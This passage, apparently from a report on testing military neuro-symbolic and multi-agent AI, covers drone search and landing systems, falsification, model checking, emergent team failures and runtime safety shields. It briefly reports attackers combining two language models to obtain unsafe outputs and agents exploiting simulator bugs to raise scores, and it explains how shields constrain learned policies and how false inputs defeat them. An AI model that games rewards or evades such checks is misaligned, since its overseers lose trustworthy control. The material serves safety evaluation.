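| Baseline | NEUSIS | No | 36.2% | 24.4% |
| Baseline | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.3% | 30.6% |
| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | No | 40.3% | 41.3% |
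| NEUSIS | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.8% | 52.1% |

The baseline's 29.6% overstates its performance, because its detector produced many false reports and a target counted as found if any one report was right. F1, which falls when reports are false, better reflects how little an operator could have relied on the baseline.

For a tester, the most interesting result is that the world model's benefit depended on the planner. It raised the share of targets found by about 0.1 percentage points with the baseline planner and by more than 21 percentage points with the NEUSIS planner. Cai and colleagues explain that their planner's routes show each car from more directions, which gives the system more sightings to combine. A team that had tested the world model only with the baseline planner might have concluded that it hardly helped. Interactions between parts can evidently produce large benefits as well as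 faults, and testing the parts separately can miss both.

The planner found only 54.5% of the targets when the researchers tested it with a substitute sensor that made no mistakes. The complete system, with its imperfect cameras, found more, probably because the substitute reported cars only within 25 metres. A Phase 1 experiment that assumes perfect perception therefore does not necessarily set an upper limit on the whole system's performance.

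These results are weaker evidence for ANSR's hypothesis than the doubled success rate suggests. The baseline's planner, Fields2Cover, is itself symbolic, so the experiment compares a good hybrid of neural and symbolic parts with a simple one. NEUSIS also used different vision networks, including one that the team had tuned to recognise the types and colours of cars. The scores cover targets, reports and search times, but they do not count entries into keep-out zones or separate ordinary scenes from altered ones, so they cannot show whether the system would meet the 5% target. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and relied on accurate positions and maps, which an enemy who jams satellite navigation would try to deny.

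### The results still missing

No results from Phase 2 or the live exercise appear to be public. As of April 2025, DARPA's web page for the programme, *ANSR*, described its aims but gave no results. Phase 3 was originally scheduled to end around the start of 2027, but DARPA announced the teams eight months after the start date it had used for budgeting, so the live exercise may be late.

The budget suggests that the programme is winding down. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* reports that spending was due to fall from $19 million in fiscal 2025 to $4 million in 2026. It attributes the drop to a budget reorganisation and, "likely", to the programme nearing completion. DARPA has also asked industry for proposals for CLARA, a newer programme that also combines machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers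 ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. The request shows that DARPA is still interested in the idea, but it doesn't show whether the first programme worked.

The undated project page for *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* at Vanderbilt University, one of the participants, describes the expected advantages in engineering effort, verifiability, performance and safety, but states that nobody has yet substantiated them "in convincing, scaled examples". The project's plans include a testing framework and a small autonomous drone.

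### Good rules and wrong surfaces

A newer system, described in *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), chooses where a drone should land and makes it easier to see where the errors come from. A network divides the camera picture into surfaces such as grass, water and paving. The software turns these into a graph of regions, with probabilities for what each region is and how it relates to its neighbours. Rules then reject unsafe regions, such as those near a person, and rank the rest by the needs of the mission.

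A language model drafted the rules before deployment, and experts tested and corrected them. The language model is not used during flight. The experts could change a safety distance without retraining the network, and the software records which rules led to each decision.

In 61 of 72 simulated scenarios, NEUROSYMLAND chose a point inside the area that people had marked as safe. Four rival systems did so in between 37 and 57 scenarios. NEUROSYMLAND's lead is convincing over the weaker rivals but not over the best one, PEACE. Even if NEUROSYMLAND succeeded wherever PEACE did and in four more scenarios, all four differences would favour the same system one time in eight by chance alone.

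Safety margins were mixed as well. Among successful choices, the median distance to the nearest obstacle was 120 pixels for NEUROSYMLAND and 84 for PEACE. But in the closest fifth of cases, NEUROSYMLAND chose points within 28 pixels of an obstacle, compared with 42 for PEACE. A safety tester would care more about those cases than about the median. Another rival, SegOpticalFlow, proposed a site in only 63 scenarios and was right in 53 of them, about the same proportion as NEUROSYMLAND's 61 out of 72. The test counts declining to choose a site as a failure, though an army might prefer that to a bad landing.

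Qian and colleagues inspected the failures and concluded that most seemed to come from perception. In one scene, the network labelled the paved landing area "gravel" and some pipes "paved area", so the rules were applied correctly to a false description of the ground. The system still worked when the network mislabelled a few small patches as water, because the rules took into account whole regions and their surroundings. The rules could therefore tolerate scattered errors but not a consistent swap of labels, similar to the swapped concepts in the laboratory experiments.

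The 100 hardware-in-the-loop trials measured time, memory and power use, and involved no landings. The researchers ran the software on a small computer suitable for a drone and fed it recorded images from the simulator. Each image took 1.04 seconds to process, including 0.56 seconds for building the graph, 0.42 for perception and 0.02 for the rules. One answer a second may be enough for choosing a site, but a drone descending at 3 metres per second would drop 3 metres between answers. The test scenarios also contained few moving obstacles.

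### From a simulated network to a testbed

Computer networks seem easier to simulate than snow, since they are already made of software. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues built agents at Vanderbilt University that defend a small network against an intruder (*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, 2024). The symbolic part is a behaviour tree, a readable plan that switches between tasks as conditions change. Learned components choose defensive actions and recognise the attacker's strategy.

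The researchers first evolved the tree in an abstract game in which a firefighter with limited information contains a spreading fire. They then trained the learned components for CybORG, a widely used network simulator. One simulated attacker uses full knowledge of the network to go straight to the most important server. Another explores and compromises each machine before moving on. The team added a third that starts by exploring and switches to the direct attack at a random time. The agent's average reward was 39% higher than that of a state-of-the-art method.

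That reward is meaningful only if CybORG is accurate. *CybORG++* (2024) describes bugs in the version used for this challenge, including one that confused two kinds of decoy, and concludes that they probably influenced the strategies of defending agents. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) adds that CybORG lacks some of the actions available to real defenders. An agent trained in such a simulator may learn to raise its score by exploiting a bug.

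Vanderbilt also has an emulation testbed, where agents face a reproduction of a network instead of variables that represent one. According to a progress report on SoS-VO, a website for security research, tests of the agents' monitoring methods highlighted differences between CybORG and the testbed. The report gives no figures, so nobody outside the team can tell how much of the 39% would carry over to the testbed. A later report on SoS-VO describes evaluation in both settings as ongoing and its results as preliminary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) similarly warns that the same attack may unfold differently on a real testbed.

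### Searching for a failure

Running thousands of random missions can be a slow way to find a rare fault. Search-based falsification uses the result of each simulated run to choose the next, aiming to find a run that violates the specification.

1. The tester describes a family of scenes. A language such as Scenic, from the University of California, Berkeley, allows a short program to state what may appear, over what ranges and under what conditions. The program might place one hospital in the valley, vary the fog and wind, and require the drone to start at least a kilometre away. Keno and colleagues planned to use Scenic to automate HAMERITT's scenarios.
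2. The simulator runs one scene and records the drone's path.
3. A formula scores how close the run came to a violation. Here the score is the smallest value, over all times t and all hospitals h, of distance(drone, h) − 500 metres. A negative score means that the drone broke the rule.
4. A search algorithm picks a new scene that it expects to score lower, often by making small changes to the worst scene so far.
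5. The search stops when a score falls below zero or the computing time runs out.

Suppose the drone flies straight towards a hospital at 10 metres per second plus any tailwind, and takes four seconds to turn away after detecting it. Fog shortens the range of detection. A search might go like this:

| Run | Detection range | Tailwind | Closest approach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 m | 0 m/s | 560 m | 60 |
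| 2 | 600 m | 5 m/s | 540 m | 40 |
| 3 | 570 m | 5 m/s | 510 m | 10 |
| 4 | 570 m | 8 m/s | 498 m | −2 |

Neither condition causes the violation alone. The score is 30 with the same fog and no wind, and 28 with the same wind and clear air. A test that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would have shown three passes, but not that the results were getting worse.

The same method can find the drone's shuttling because it runs the detector, rules and aircraft together. But the tester needs a specification that shuttling would violate, such as a requirement to search every cell before the battery runs down. A test that scores only distance from hospitals would give a high score to a drone that shuttles outside the limit until it runs out of power.

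The search also depends on scores that change gradually. Suppose the detector misses hospitals with one roof pattern. The distance score may stay at 60 for every other roof and then fall to −500, so the algorithm does little better than guessing. In a neuro-symbolic design, the tester can avoid this problem by reading the detector's confidence before the rules use it. If the software discards any hospital that scores below 0.8, the search can follow the confidence down from 0.97 to 0.91 to 0.84 and get closer to the failure, even though the drone's path has not changed.

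A failure in simulation still needs checking. Testers can remove details from the scene until only those needed for the failure remain, then recreate them on the range with a mock hospital. If the real drone also comes too close, the drone has a fault; otherwise, the simulator may have one.

### When the search finds nothing

A guided search that finds no failures does not provide a failure rate, because its runs depend on one another and concentrate on scenes the algorithm rated as promising. The result shows only that this search, with this score and computing time, found no violation among the scenes the tester described. This evidence is stronger if the same search quickly finds deliberately planted faults.

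Random sampling does support a rate. By the failure-free bound, 9,000 independent clean missions limit it to about 1 in 3,000, for those scenes and in that simulator. Extending the claim to the real drone requires another term:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of missions that succeed in simulation but fail in reality

Only real flights can measure the last term directly. If the army recreates 100 randomly chosen simulated missions on the range and none fails, the upper limit on the last term is about 3%, and so is the limit on the total. The 100 flights would have given the same limit without any simulation. The thousands of simulated missions still help find faults, but they add almost nothing to the statistical claim unless the army has other grounds for trusting the simulator.

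Those grounds have to come from checking the simulator for its intended use. Engineers can look for coding errors, such as CybORG's mixed-up decoys. They can also compare simulated and recorded flights in the same wind, and run the detector on real and artificial pictures of the same street. A simulator that passed the first comparison but failed the second would be suitable for testing the planner but would give misleading results for the detector. Keno and colleagues planned to improve HAMERITT's flight dynamics before the live tests, which would help with manoeuvres but would not make the artificial snow look more realistic.

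Besides a count of passes, matched flights can show how much real margins differ from simulated ones. If the drone's real closest approach stays within 10 metres of the simulated figure on flight after flight, and the simulated margin is never below 60 metres, the army has some reason to expect that real margins will stay positive. This reasoning works for errors that grow gradually, such as drift in the wind, but fails if the detector finds a hospital in simulation and misses it in reality, because the margin can then change by hundreds of metres in a single flight.

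## Unexpected behaviour in teams of machines

A single search drone can fail because of interactions between its own parts. In a team, interactions between drones can also cause a failure, even when every drone is simple and meets its specification.

### Four drones and eight sectors

Suppose four drones keep watch over a valley that the army has divided into eight numbered sectors. They share a map showing when a drone last visited each sector. A visit takes one minute, including the flight there, and a drone updates the map as it sets off. Every drone follows the same rule: go to the sector that has gone unvisited for longest, and choose the lowest number if several tie.

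Flying alone, each drone visits all eight sectors every eight minutes, as its specification requires. Four drones together still take eight minutes, not the quarter of that time the army expects, because they launch together, read the same map and apply the same rule, and so all follow the same route.

| Minute | Sectors the army expects them to visit | Sectors they visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
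| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

The team still takes eight minutes to return to a sector, and three of the drones contribute nothing. Adding four more would not help.

Component tests cannot find this fault, because every drone follows its rule correctly at every step. The army calculated 8 ÷ 4 = 2 on the assumption that the drones would choose different sectors, but no drone's specification mentions the other drones. The fact that all four drones passed their tests supports a claim about the team only if somebody also shows how the drones affect one another. Readable rules do not prevent emergent behaviour, since the drones in this example follow such rules and use no neural network.

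A test of the whole team can miss the fault too. If a soldier launches the drones by hand, fifteen seconds apart, the first marks sector 1 on the map, and the second reads the mark and takes sector 2. The team then covers the valley every two minutes. The fault appears only when software launches all four drones at the same moment.

### Checking every possible run

Model checking can search all such timings. A model checker takes a simplified description of a system, made up of distinct states and the permitted steps between them, and explores every state the system can reach. The tester writes the requirement in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For the drones, it might be:

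always, for every sector s: within 2 minutes, some drone visits s

If the requirement can fail, the checker produces a counterexample. In one two-minute counterexample, all four drones visit sector 1 and then sector 2, leaving the other six sectors unseen.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, applied the method to Alpha, an algorithm meant to keep a swarm within radio range without a leader. Each robot follows three rules:

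- Keep moving forward by default.
- On losing contact with another robot, turn round if too few contacts remain.
- On regaining contact, turn in a random direction.

All the robots in the group were required to be connected eventually. Earlier researchers had found that the group could fail to meet this requirement, and Antuña and colleagues found the same. In one counterexample, three robots all end up moving south in a repeating loop, and one never rejoins the others.

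The main obstacle is state explosion. On an 8-by-8 grid, each robot in the model has 64 possible positions, 4 directions and 2 modes of movement, or 512 combinations. Three robots, plus a variable for whose turn it is to move, give 512³ × 3, or about 403 million states. A fourth robot would raise this to about 275 billion.

Antuña and colleagues used symmetry to reduce the number of states. If the whole swarm shifts two cells east or makes a quarter turn, the robots are still in the same places relative to one another, so the checker can treat the two arrangements as one. They described every robot's position relative to one reference robot, so that the reference robot's own position and direction no longer mattered. This cut the 403 million states to 3.1 million. The largest grid the checker could handle with three robots grew from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16, and one check on a smaller grid took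 7 minutes instead of almost 10 hours.

The saving depends on every place being alike. In a valley with a hospital, the model must also record where the hospital is relative to the reference robot. On the 8 by 8 grid, that variable has 64 possible values, as many as the reference robot's position had, so most of the saving disappears.

How the model treats time also matters. Antuña and colleagues left out the case where all robots move at once, because in their model two robots could then swap cells, which real robots cannot do. This was sensible for Alpha but would be a serious mistake for the four drones, because drones that take turns choose different sectors. The checker would prove that the team covers the valley every two minutes, but the proof would apply only to drones that never launch together.

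### Any number of robots

An army that has checked a team of four drones may later lose one or buy ten more. Parameterised verification tries to cover every team size in one proof. The tester describes each type of robot once, as a template, and leaves the number of copies open.

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) describes a tool that searches backwards from an unsafe state. A formula such as "two robots are in the restricted area" describes that state without fixing the number of other robots. The tool computes which states could lead there in one step, then which could lead to those, and so on. A team of some size is unsafe if the search reaches a permitted starting state, and teams of every size are safe if the search runs out of new states without reaching one.

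The main example is a swarm attacking a position that a robot cannon defends. Attackers must pass through one of two waypoints. The cannon can block one with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at the other, where each shot destroys at least one robot. A lone attacker can't get through if the cannon follows this plan, but two that arrive together might, because the shot may destroy only one of them. Testing the plan against a single attacker, however many times, would not reveal this weakness.

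Other methods look for a cutoff, a team size beyond which adding robots cannot change the answer. If the cutoff is five, checking teams of up to five covers all larger ones. A cutoff does not always exist, and Felli and colleagues point out that some procedures then stop without an answer. Their method needs no cutoff, but it is guaranteed to finish only if the rules and the unsafe condition have a restricted form.

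These methods suit the symbolic half of a neuro-symbolic drone, which has a manageable number of states and explicit rules. The detector does not fit into such a model. A tester could instead assume that the detector may or may not report any given hospital. This covers every miss, but the keep-out rule would then fail in the model however good the real detector is.

### Teams of neural networks

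In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) worked directly with the agents' neural networks. These networks are recurrent, meaning they carry a memory from one step to the next, so an agent's choice can depend on everything it has seen. The surroundings can also change in ways the agents do not control, such as gusts of wind.

The method extends interval propagation from the layers of one network to steps in time. It propagates the range of possible initial states step by step through the networks, their memories and the surroundings. When the ranges become too wide to give a definite answer, the tool switches to an exact solver, first using the ranges to rule out cases.

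In the team experiment, two or four simulated agents had to spread out over the same number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had a network with two recurrent layers of eight units. Hosseini and colleagues checked up to nine time steps, from any starting positions in a square, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They checked whether the first agent would reach a landmark and stay there, and whether it would keep coming back to one. The paper reports that the first property held and the second failed. These results contradict each other, because an agent that stays at a landmark also keeps coming back to one, so the labels have probably been swapped.

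The two properties concern only the first agent. Four agents that all crowded onto the same landmark would satisfy both, just as each of the four drones satisfies its own specification. The experiment showed that a verifier can handle several interacting networks for a few steps, but it did not prove that the agents spread out.

Single-agent tests give a better idea of how long the computation takes. For a simulated moon lander, checking its tilt after ten steps took about 400 to 550 seconds, compared with 1,400 to 2,240 seconds for an earlier exact method. If each step lasted one second, ten steps would cover ten seconds of a drone's flight.

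The tool can sometimes prove that a system will stay safe forever by finding an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. If all states in the set are safe, the system always stays safe. Hosseini and colleagues used this method to prove, within 12 seconds, that one controller would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely, although the proof applies to a simplified version of the physics. Two of four such checks on another controller were inconclusive. The researchers also proved that no procedure can settle every such question over unlimited time.

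### Five robots in a cloakroom

Each of these proofs is about a model, so someone has to check how well the model matches real robots. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared several levels of description for the same swarm. Five robots, each 25 centimetres across, had to find three carriers in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square and take them to a delivery area. The robots moved at random and steered round obstacles.

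The researchers set requirements for the swarm as a whole. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one at a time could enter the amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots were allowed to stand still outside the delivery area for more than ten seconds, which means none in a swarm of five.

They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built a formal model that counts how many robots are searching, carrying or avoiding a collision, instead of following each robot. They then used a model checker to test about 55 properties of the formal model.

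All the levels agreed that the swarm broke the fire-exit rule, but they differed on how badly. In the formal model, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 one-second steps when the data came from the simple simulator, and for 46 when they came from the detailed one. The real robots did worse:

| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
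| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the gaps to the robots' random movements, differences in how the controllers worked at each level, and small simulation errors that add up during a trial. Five physical trials are too few to separate these causes. The tracking cameras also sometimes lost robots, once for almost 23 seconds.

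The agreement on the broken rule is weak evidence for the method, because the answer was easy to guess. The robots had no information about where the fire exit was. The red zone covers 11.5% of the floor, so at least one of five randomly placed robots would be in it about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds in 200. The formal model's probabilities also came from the simulations, so its agreement with them was not independent confirmation.

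The disagreement on times is more useful to an army. If a rule had allowed robots to block the exit for up to a minute per trial, the swarm would, on average, have passed in both simulators and failed on the floor. The formal model did reveal behaviour that nobody had asked for, with robots spending more time avoiding one another than working. The researchers warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress.

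### Strategies that the designers did not foresee

The cloakroom robots followed rules that people had written, but agents that learn by competing with one another can also develop strategies that nobody programmed. The best-known controlled example comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see them, the seekers scored when one could, and neither team was rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

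Over hundreds of millions of rounds, each team's success pushed the other to adapt. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then locked the ramps before the seekers could use them. The seekers responded by using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding the box to the shelter, so the hiders learned to lock the boxes too. The researchers had not known that their world allowed some of these strategies. Box riding worked because an agent could push itself along even when it was not on the ground, and a box it held moved with it.

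Real boxes do not behave like this, so the trick would not carry over to a battlefield, but the way it developed is more relevant to testers. Seekers trained only against hiders without shelters would have had no reason to learn about ramps, and no test of them would have shown box riding. A team that keeps learning against an enemy may go through similar stages after the army has finished testing it.

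### Teams of language-model agents

Teams of language models add another difficulty, because their members often communicate in ordinary language. In a typical design, an orchestrator agent divides a job among subagents and combines their answers. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed test practices for military AI agents, describe four pathways by which such a team can behave in ways that tests of its members do not predict.

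They use "emergence" to mean behaviour that testers cannot trace to any one component. The four drones are a simple example, since each drone's log contains only correct decisions.

In joint inconsistency, each answer is valid on its own but the answers contradict one another. For example, one agent might plan fuel deliveries on the assumption that a unit reaches a bridge at 06:00, while another plans a strike on the assumption that the unit has crossed by 04:00. Both plans may pass review, and the contradiction arises only when the orchestrator combines them. Richard and colleagues point out that human staff used to catch such conflicts while coordinating, and that this check disappears when an orchestrator takes over the coordination.

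Errors can also spread between agents. A scouting agent might report "possibly a truck", a summarising agent might shorten this to "truck", and a planning agent might then write "enemy supply truck at the bridge". Each agent that relays an error makes it look better established. Richard and colleagues report that whether errors grow or fade depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

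The remaining pathway is configuration, the effect of how builders put the team together. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, the choice of software framework for connecting the agents can affect performance about as much as the choice of model. If so, testing the model alone covers only part of what determines performance.

Richard and colleagues' most direct evidence that safe parts can form an unsafe whole is an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024). An attacker who used two models together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker combined the models on purpose, so the result does not show how often an ordinary team would fail. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly inferred the problems for military testing from how agents and test methods work, without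 testing any system.

### Are the effects larger than the noise?

To see how a team differs from its parts, a tester must separate real effects from chance. Richard and colleagues write that seven of ten recent coordination designs reported effects smaller than the noise between runs. The figure comes from *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026), but the results in that paper support a narrower claim.

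Kaliyev and Maryanskyy gave a set of customer-service tasks to agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and let them attempt each task twice. Some agents worked without help, some received a summary of earlier failures at the start, and some received a warning whenever they repeated an action from a failed attempt. On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to share, so all three arrangements should have scored about the same.

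Differences between the groups of agents often did not repeat in a second series of tasks. In the first series of 100 tasks, agents with summaries beat those with warnings by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. In the second, they did 3 points worse. The cleanest comparison, between agents with warnings and agents with no help, showed a gap of 10 points in the first series and none in the second. With both series combined, the 95% confidence interval for that gap ran from −2 to 12 points.

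Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then listed ten published gains, seven of them below 12 points. The gains come from eight papers that used other models, tasks and measures, including a text-similarity score and programming tasks. The 12-point figure is also the upper end of an interval that depends on the number of tasks as well as the noise, and a small trial with airline tasks showed gaps of about zero. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy state that the list is not a verdict on the designs and that any of the gains may be real. The list therefore does not show that the seven smaller gains were within the noise of their own tests.

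The experiment does show how easily one series of tests can mislead. By their calculation, detecting a real improvement of 10 points requires testing both arrangements on the same set of about 250 tasks, and detecting one of 5 points requires about 1,000. The public benchmark has 114 tasks. An army comparing two ways of organising its agents on a few dozen exercises could easily choose the worse one.

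### Fixed messages and simpler teams

Builders can make teams more predictable by giving up some flexibility. Ten agents that can all message one another have 90 one-way channels to test, but there are only 18 if one agent is an orchestrator and the other nine can exchange messages only with it. A fixed message format also makes the team more predictable. If a report has separate fields for the object, its position, the time and the detector's confidence, "possibly a truck" is less likely to become "truck" as the report is passed on.

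Richard and colleagues discuss several measures of this kind. Structured handovers can record who gave which agent authority for a task and whether the agent completed it. Testers can insert known errors into messages and track how far they spread, using a published list of 14 failure types as a checklist. If the army adds an agent or changes the structure, it tests the whole team again, because testers learn little about the team from testing the new agent alone. They also recommend buying models from different suppliers, since agents built on the same model may all fail for the same reason.

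A check at each handover can reject a position outside the valley, but it will accept a plausible position that is wrong. Monitoring each member separately can also miss a failure of the whole team. *Developing Multi-Agent Systems with Degrees of Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Dennis, Farrell and Fisher, 2023) proposes choosing a neural or symbolic agent for each task according to the speed, accuracy and transparency the task needs, then monitoring whether each agent delivers them. All four drones would satisfy such a monitor while the team left most of the valley unwatched.

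The simplest solution is to give each drone two sectors of its own. Each sector then gets a visit every two minutes, and the drones no longer affect one another's choices, so testing them separately is enough to test the team. But if the enemy shoots down a drone, no other drone will watch its two sectors.

Alternatively, each drone could reserve a sector on the map before leaving, with the lowest-numbered drone winning any tie. Three survivors would then still visit every sector at least once every three minutes. This version needs more testing because the drones depend on one another again. For instance, if a drone reserves sector 5 and crashes on the way, the others will avoid sector 5 until somebody cancels the reservation.

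## Monitoring and constraining systems while they operate

Testers can plan for a drone that crashes while holding a reservation, but they can't plan for everything the team's shared map will contain after two months of losses, repairs, edited rules and enemy deception. Some evidence is therefore available only in service, when the system faces a real opponent and carries its records from one mission to the next.

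A shield, the symbolic check on unsafe actions, can make gathering evidence this way less dangerous by stepping in when the system errs. Testers can also use its log of blocked actions to see what the network would have done in real conditions.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to systems that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Their method has four steps, which work as follows for a drone approaching a hospital:

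1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic. The keep-out rule becomes G(distance ≥ 500 m), where G means "at every step".
2. They build an abstract model that leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule. Suppose it records only the drone's distance from the hospital, in hundreds of metres, and its speed, from 0 to 3. At each step the drone can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it. It then flies that many hundred metres towards the hospital.
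3. A program finds the states from which the drone can obey the rule for ever. It starts with every state at 500 metres or more and removes any from which all choices lead out of the set. It repeats this until no more states drop out.
4. During the mission, the shield allows only actions that lead to one of the remaining states.

In this model, the first pass of step 3 removes speed 2 at 500 metres, because braking to speed 1 would still take the drone to 400 metres. It also removes speed 3 at 500 and 600 metres. The second pass removes speed 3 at 700 metres, because braking takes the drone to speed 2 at 500 metres, which the first pass removed. A third pass changes nothing. The drone therefore needs at least 500 metres at speeds 0 and 1, 600 metres at speed 2, and 800 metres at speed 3.

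If the drone is 800 metres from the hospital and moving at speed 2, the shield prevents it from accelerating. Accelerating would take it to 500 metres, which still satisfies the rule, but at speed 3 it could not stop until it was 200 metres away.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat step 3 as a game against the surroundings. They keep a state only if the system has a choice that works whatever the surroundings do. In their main example, a shield controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once open, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and it can let in 2 litres a second while nothing flows out. The shield therefore prevents it from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

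The guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows. If a tailwind pushes the drone further in one step than the model permits, the proof no longer applies. Software can detect many such departures by comparing each step with the model, and every one it detects should be reported to testers.

### Before or after the network's choice

A shield can limit the network's options before it chooses an action or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a version in which the network ranks several actions and the shield selects the highest-ranked safe one, so the result stays closer to the network's ranking.

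Placing the shield after the network suits an army that buys a finished detector and planner, because the network needs no changes and no information about the shield. It also produces better evidence, because the log records each unsafe action that the network would have taken. Those actions cannot be recorded if the network is given only safe options.

However, a network that trains behind such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. If the network chooses an unsafe action and receives the reward for the safe action that replaced it, training does not discourage the unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, in that case, the shield must stay on after training. Penalising the unsafe choice helps, but they note that it does not guarantee that the final network avoids it. An army that removed the shield to save computing power would field a different system from the one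 it tested.

### A correct shield and a wrong position

Suppose the drone's navigation places it 100 metres further from the hospital than it really is. The drone reports 600 metres at speed 1 and proposes to keep that speed. The shield calculates that this will put the drone at 500 metres and speed 1, which is permitted, so it allows the move. The drone is then actually 400 metres from the hospital. The rule, the model and the calculation were all correct, and the log records no violation.

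If the army knows that the error never exceeds 100 metres, it can build the shield for a limit of 600 metres instead. This puts 44% more ground around each hospital off limits. The wider limit still fails if the enemy jams satellite navigation and the error grows to 300 metres. No margin protects a hospital that the detector misses.

The rule that an operator must approve each position sent to the artillery is much easier to enforce. A shield can check the message log for the approval without interpreting any images, although it can't verify that the operator was right to give it. A tester could therefore sort a system's rules by whether they depend on learned concepts, and devote most of the flight tests to those that do.

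### Experiments with shielded learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a robot in a grid, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score. The network received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test how well a shield works when there are errors in perception.

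Shields computed in advance can also be too cautious. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, built a system called Revel that improves its shield as the network learns. It has a neural policy f, a simple symbolic policy g, and a set of states that a verifier has proved g will never leave. In each state s, Revel applies this test:

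if every state that f(s) could lead to is in the set, do f(s); otherwise do g(s)

The verifier does not have to analyse the network, because the test detects any action that could leave the set. Anderson and colleagues compared Revel with two other learning methods, one ordinary and one designed for safe learning, on ten control tasks. Both other methods broke safety rules during training on eight of the tasks. When balancing a pendulum, the method designed for safe learning averaged 9,906 violations per run. Revel's proof rules out such violations, and Revel performed as well as or better than the ordinary method on seven tasks.

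Revel's shields required a lot of computing time, taking up an average of 87% of training time on the eight tasks with harder safety rules. In one case, the shields took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for the network.

DARPA cited this hybrid, when it launched ANSR, for staying crash-free in an unfamiliar environment. The proof covers an unfamiliar environment only if that environment stays within a worst-case model, which the researchers built by hand for each task. Anderson and colleagues list the fixed model as a limitation.

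### Shields that allow for perception errors

A shield can account for uncertainty by checking each action against several possible states. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used conformal sets, the lists of possible answers described earlier. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state on the list. They tested it on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Longer lists made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck, meaning no action was safe in every listed state.

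In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) instead track how likely each state is. They first use labelled data to estimate how often the network confuses one state with another, and express each estimate as a range. After each new reading, the shield calculates the lowest probability that an action is safe and compares it with a threshold.

In their worked example, the probability that the system is in a safe state starts between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives a reading that occurs 70–90% of the time in the safe state and 20–40% of the time in the unsafe one. The lowest probability of safety after the reading is

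(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. With a threshold of 0.6, the shield would block an action that is safe only in the safe state. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would get 0.73 and allow it.

They compared shields in simulation on a taxiing task and on a grid with obstacles. These results use the threshold that gave each shield its lowest failure rate:

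| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Taxiing: finished safely | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck | Obstacles: finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Worst case over the ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |

On the obstacle grid, the more cautious shield cut failures by more than half, but also more than halved the number of runs that finished safely. The difference in taxiing failures is weaker evidence, because chance alone could produce a gap of about nine percentage points with 200 runs per shield. The worst-case method was also impractical on the two larger tasks, which had 82 and 344 states, far fewer than a drone over a valley would have.

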